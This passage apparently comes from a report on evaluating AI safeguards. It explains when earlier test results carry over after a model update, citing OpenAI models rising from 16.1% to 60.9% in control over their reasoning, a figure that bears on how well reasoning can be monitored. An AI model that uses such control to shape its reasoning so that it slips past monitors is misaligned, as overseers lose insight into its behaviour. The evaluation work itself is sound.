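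The formula needs a history of several updates to estimate s, and most AI safeguards do not have one yet. Without that history, or after an update that has changed the system drastically, it is safer to carry over no earlier results. OpenAI's models, for example, jumped from 16.1% to 60.9% in control over their reasoning. For a jump of that size, the formula gives a value below zero, so the earlier measurement counts as zero tests.
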